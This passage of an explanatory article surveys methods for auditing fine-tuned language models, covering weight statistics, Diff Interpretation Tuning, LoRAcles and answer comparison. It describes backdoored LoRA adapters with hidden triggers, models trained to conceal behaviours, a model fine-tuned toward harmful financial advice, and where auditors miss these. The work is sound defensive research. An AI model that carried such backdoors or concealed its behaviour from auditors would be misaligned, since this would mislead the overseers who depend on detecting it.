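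The behavioural test depends on choosing phrases close to the trigger. On Qwen 1.5B, the backdoor responded to references to other RFCs (internet standards documents) but much less to other kinds of citation. When the test included no RFC phrases, it missed six poisoned adapters, all of which the weight statistic caught. On Llama, the adapters had learned to respond to the opening word "per" instead. At 7 billion parameters, the weight statistic is no longer a backup when the auditor picks the wrong phrases.

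### What an alarm is worth

A detector that performs well on a balanced test set can still be wrong most of the time on a public site, where poisoned adapters are presumably rare. Suppose that one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a detector catches 95% of poisoned adapters and flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 adapters:

| | Adapters | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |

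Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9%. The detector is still useful because it cuts the number of adapters that need a closer look by a factor of 90 and misses only five poisoned ones. But a site that deleted every flagged adapter would remove about ten harmless ones for each poisoned one.

If one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, a detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, as in the test by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every backdoor. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 harmless adapters without a false alarm, and those adapters would have to resemble the ones people upload.

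A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. If it also catches 95% of poisoned adapters and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, it would flag about 90 poisoned and 10 harmless adapters among the 1,094 already flagged. In practice the errors may overlap, because an adapter with an unusual but harmless purpose can trigger both tests.

### Models that describe a weight difference in words

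A score gives the auditor no idea what to look for. Diff Interpretation Tuning, Goel and colleagues' method for making a fine-tuned model describe its own training, produces a description instead. Across the training collection, the extra adapter minimises the average prediction error on the correct answers:

average over fine-tunes i of loss(model Mᵢ with the adapter attached, question, correct answer)

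The method named hidden topics well even when the trigger was a kind not in the training collection. With a zero-width space as the trigger, answers averaged 4.66 out of 5, almost as high as for the numerical codes used in training. The method also worked on fully fine-tuned versions of Gemma3-4B, though less well on those of Qwen3-4B.

Diff Interpretation Tuning has to run the fine-tuned model with an adapter attached, so it does not use the weights alone. The adapter can change the activations so that they reach directions in ΔW that the question alone would not reach. Goel and colleagues suggest that naming a hidden behaviour may require only triggering a variant of it. They leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets weights or activations.

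Finding the trigger was much harder. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters on the same fine-tunes to name the three-digit code that activates the behaviour. On each of five base models, the adapter got none of 100 held-out codes right. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible codes would average 0.5 correct answers over those 500 attempts, so the adapters did no better than chance.

They compare the problem to a program that scrambles its input and returns "yes" if the result matches a stored value. The code shows that the program can return "yes", but working out which input causes it is very hard. Khilar's scan did recover trigger words from the weights, but "ledger" is a single rare token, whereas the codes differ from one another only in their choice and order of ten common digits. The failure may therefore be due to the type of trigger or the method rather than a general limit on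 what can be learned from weights.

The descriptions also depend on the training collection. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that the method became less accurate when the test models had a different LoRA rank, learning rate or number of training epochs. On a collection of 520 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B, the adapter had nearly memorised the answers after 300 steps. To prevent this, they created extra training models by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes:

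θ(new) = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

The correct answer for an averaged model combines the descriptions of the two originals. On AuditBench, the 56 models trained to conceal their behaviours, averaging raised the share of correct answers by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. The gain was only 0.36 points for models that learned from documents and then received the stronger concealment training. Averaging can only recombine behaviours already in the collection, so more varied examples are still needed.

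### Reading the numbers without running the suspect

*LoRAcles* describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. The method runs the base model as the reader but never runs the fine-tuned model, so it examines the weights alone. To get enough training data, the researchers trained up to 100,000 adapters on small sets of pretraining documents and generated questions about those documents. In one example from the published data, the question is what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer describes practical advice on managing asthma.

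A version for a coding model with 30 billion parameters, documented as *LoRAcle*, shows how the weights become input. For each reading matrix it takes the 16 strongest input directions of the weight difference, and for each writing matrix the 16 strongest output directions. All of these lie in the residual stream. With seven kinds of matrix in 48 layers, there are 16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 directions. The reader's prompt contains a placeholder token for each one, and the method adds the direction to the residual stream there:

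h(new) = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Dividing by ‖v‖ removes the singular value, so the reader receives the order of the directions within each matrix but not their strength. A large change and a small one can therefore look alike.

To check that the answers depend on the weights, the developers replaced the correct weight directions with random ones or those of another fine-tune. On 181 fine-tunes outside the training collection, the prediction error on the correct answer was 1.80 with the right directions, 2.49 with random ones and 2.68 with those of another fine-tune. Directions from another fine-tune raised the error more than random ones because they led the reader towards a different answer. The reader reliably identifies the subject of a fine-tune, but it can attach the wrong name to an event it otherwise describes correctly.

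*LoRAcles* reports in its abstract the best results so far on AuditBench and the first real success at describing triggers that have a meaning, such as a topic. ceselder's model card, *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, gives scores for one version trained on 25,000 adapters. That version gave six answers for each AuditBench model, and at least one was right for 48.2% of the models. Only 13.1% of the individual answers were right, so an auditor would have to check many wrong leads. These scores are probably somewhat too high because they come from the training checkpoint that did best on AuditBench itself.

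In a separate series of tests, increasing the number of directions per matrix from one to 32 raised the share of models in which this version found the behaviour from 8.9% to 35.7%. The table compares the AuditBench results with those of the cut that keeps only the strongest direction.

| Method | Runs the fine-tuned model | Result on AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Yes | about 15% of answers |
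| The same, with averaged models | Yes | about 20% of answers |
| LoRAcle for Qwen3-14B | No | 13.1% of answers; 48.2% of models in six answers |
| Strongest direction only | Yes, after the cut | 85–98% of document models and 18–38% of transcript models in ten guesses |

These figures can't be used to rank the detectors, because the studies used different questions and grading methods. ceselder found that grading against looser descriptions of the behaviours multiplied scores by 1.3 to 2.5. Still, the simple cut did so well on the document models that no trained reader has yet shown a clear advantage on them.

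*LoRAcles* acknowledges that its readers invent details and report only the most prominent changes. The second weakness is serious when a backdoor is a small part of a fine-tune, because an auditor who asks what the model learned from fine-tuning may get an accurate description of the harmless part and no mention of the backdoor.

A detector that reads every weight doesn't have to choose the strongest directions, but its input quickly becomes too large. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to interpret the raw weights of toy networks, a method that requires too much computation beyond a few million parameters. The model was trained on harmless abnormalities and then tested on backdoors. Its AUC was 0.93 for backdoors that work through attention, 0.81 for a wider mix and 0.74 for a type that takes another route through the network. It had apparently learned to recognise one route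 rather than backdoors in general.

### Comparing only the answers

An auditor can also have a language model compare what the two models write, without examining their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two ways of doing this on 1,000 real chat prompts. The first has a language model list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The second passes the answers through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

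The two methods were about equally accurate on 500 new prompts. The first gave broader descriptions, such as greater use of tables, while the second identified the characters that form a table. Although the second uses a tool from interpretability research, both methods compare only the models' answers, so the result is not evidence that comparing answers works as well as comparing weights or activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues' output comparison was competitive with weight and activation comparisons, but it used the models' token scores, which contain more information than their finished answers.

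Comparing answers worked for behaviour that ordinary prompts sometimes bring out. Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The description applied to only 17 of 500 test prompts (3.4%), but it picked out the right model every time. The first method also detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. Comparing answers from two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public, showed that the share with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

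Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They detected that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues later examined the answers and found that the model never stated its assumption on these prompts, so no comparison of the answers could have revealed it. They think access to the model's internals plausibly could have.
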